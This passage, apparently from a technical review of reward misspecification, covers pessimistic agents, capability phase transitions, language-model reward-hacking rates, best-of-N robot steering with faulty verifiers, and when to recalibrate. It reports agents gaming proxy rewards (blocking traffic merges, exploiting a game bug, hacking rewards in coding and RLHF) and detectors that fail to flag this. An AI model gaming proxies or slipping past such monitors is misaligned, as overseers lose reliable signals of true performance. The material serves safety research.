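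They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but the proof doesn't show how to find the coefficient. Their result about information also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about outcomes in other groups. A reward model that generalizes well might need much less information.

### Pessimism

If the ambiguity set contains the true model, better search raises a pessimistic agent's guaranteed value. A policy's true value is never below its worst-case value, and a stronger optimizer finds a policy whose worst case is at least as good. But the agent also has to find each policy's worst case, and if it gets better at finding policies but not at finding the models in which they fail, it may choose a policy whose failures it has overlooked.

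A modest increase in data can offset the random errors that extra search exploits. In the earlier formula, the margin for *m* actions depends on ln(*m*/δ). With δ = 0.05, increasing *m* from 1,000 to a million requires only 1.7 times as many records per action to keep the same margin. But more records don't correct an error that every model in the set shares, and more search makes the agent more likely to find that error.

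Cohen and Hutter prove that, as data accumulate, the predictions of the models in the agent's ambiguity set become accurate for the behaviour the agent actually follows. Their predictions may still differ for behaviour it has never tried, and the agent's caution is most useful there.

A richer class of models can be more likely to contain the true one, but it can also give each model less prior weight. If the prior weight of the doctored world, *w*_*E*, halves, the agent can leave out only half as much posterior probability and keep the same bound. A 95% pessimistic agent would have to become 97.5% pessimistic.

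### What happens as agents get stronger

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty proxies, without penalizing departures from a base policy. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. Four of those five showed a *phase transition*, a size at which behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward dropped sharply.

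In a traffic simulation like the one described earlier, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, and only larger ones blocked it to raise the average speed. In another test, when the agent could control acceleration more precisely, its proxy reward stayed roughly constant while its true reward fell, so a designer watching only the proxy would have seen no warning.

They also tested three detectors that compared an agent's actions with a trusted policy's. Each performed close to chance on at least one task. Measuring an agent's distance from a base policy may therefore fail to show when the agent has crossed a threshold.

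Greater capability didn't always cause harm. In the video game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew more skilfully and did better on the true objective, which was to score points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still.

More recent evidence from language models is also mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports hacking rates of 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results on long coding tasks, though the gaps never disappeared. This may be because stronger models can write the program properly and have less need for shortcuts.

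The type of training may matter more than model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). That survey warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

### More candidates for a robot

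In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of search budget directly. A robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each one, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the one with the highest score. The researchers ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each, with an accurate verifier and with three faulty ones.

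With the accurate verifier, increasing *n* from 1 to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, safe completions rose only to 47.0% on average, and violations fell only to 9.1%. More search still helped slightly overall but did harm on some tasks. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with a verifier that exaggerated how strongly the arm would respond, increasing *n* from 30 to 75 reduced safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues selected these examples after seeing the results, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

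Increasing *n*, the number of candidate actions, gave the robot more chances to pick an action whose danger the verifier had missed. When the verifier misjudged objects' positions, a rule that rejected every action predicted to be unsafe still let the robot choose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates, and at 161 with 75. No filter based on the same predictions could have caught those actions.

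They also tried choosing at random among the 75 candidates, with a sharpness parameter β that sets how strongly the choice favours higher scores. Larger values of β are *less* conservative here. A β of 16 worked well for a verifier that underestimated the arm's response, 8 for one that overestimated it and 2 for position errors. No value gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations for every type of error.

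Refitting the weights on safety and progress was also unreliable. It helped somewhat when the verifier overestimated the arm's response, but violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1% when the verifier underestimated it. For position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and safe completions rose slightly, but so did violations.

### Better reward models

Improvements to the proxy can make more optimization safe. Gao and colleagues found this for larger reward models, and Aouad and colleagues derive how the KL budget should grow with the number of comparisons, *M*. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is

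$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\ln(1+2fM)\}}$$

where *D* is the budget, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and *f* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *D* exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't increase this limit and may lead to overoptimization.

Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the logarithm by about 2.3 nats. The gain the researchers prove achievable grows more slowly, as if the budget had increased by about 1.2 nats. A developer could therefore add between 1.2 and 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. Nobody knows *f* for a real model, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a tested budget than for choosing the first one.

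In their experiments, the best achievable gold score rose roughly with the square root of ln *M* as *M* increased from 600 to 300,000. As with the earlier guarantees, more ratings don't justify a larger budget if the labellers share a consistent bias.

Reward models can also improve without more data. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models to resist attempts to fool them. Language models trained with these reward models stayed closer to the reference model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared reward models using best-of-*n* with up to 405 samples. The standard reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model gave them the lowest.

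### When to recalibrate

A designer can decide what to remeasure by checking which inputs to the calibration have changed.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New base model | Average hidden cost *k*, correlation *r*, rates of rare harms, and any log used for conformal calibration |
| New reward model | *k*, *r*, the scale and range of rewards, and a trusted judge's ratings at several values of β |
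| New actions or tools | *B*, κ, whether the baseline action is still harmless, and how the base policy uses the new tools |
| More training or search | Any fitted β, λ or *n*, and *B* and κ if the agent can now carry out new plans |

Extra search alone doesn't require a new *q*, provided the agent is still an exact quantilizer with the same base policy and proxy.

Small changes to the base policy or reward model may not require new measurements. If a new base policy makes no action more than *c* times as likely as the old one did, and each action's hidden cost is unchanged, *k* can grow at most *c*-fold. Multiplying *q* by *c* then preserves the old limit on hidden cost. For example, if *c* = 1.5, *q* would rise from 0.1 to 0.15. If a new reward model never scores an answer more than 0.002 higher than the old one, *k* rises by at most 0.002.

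These shortcuts rarely suit a major upgrade, because two language models can give the same long answer vastly different probabilities, which makes *c* enormous. If the new model can use a tool that the old one never used, *c* is infinite.

The evidence for a fitted setting extends only as far as the strongest optimization the designer tested. A designer who plans to deploy a robot with *n* = 30 should also test it in simulation at *n* = 75. If performance collapses there, a modest increase in search after deployment could be dangerous. After a major upgrade, the designer should return to a more conservative setting before testing looser ones, and check that the judge can still recognize the new agent's mistakes.
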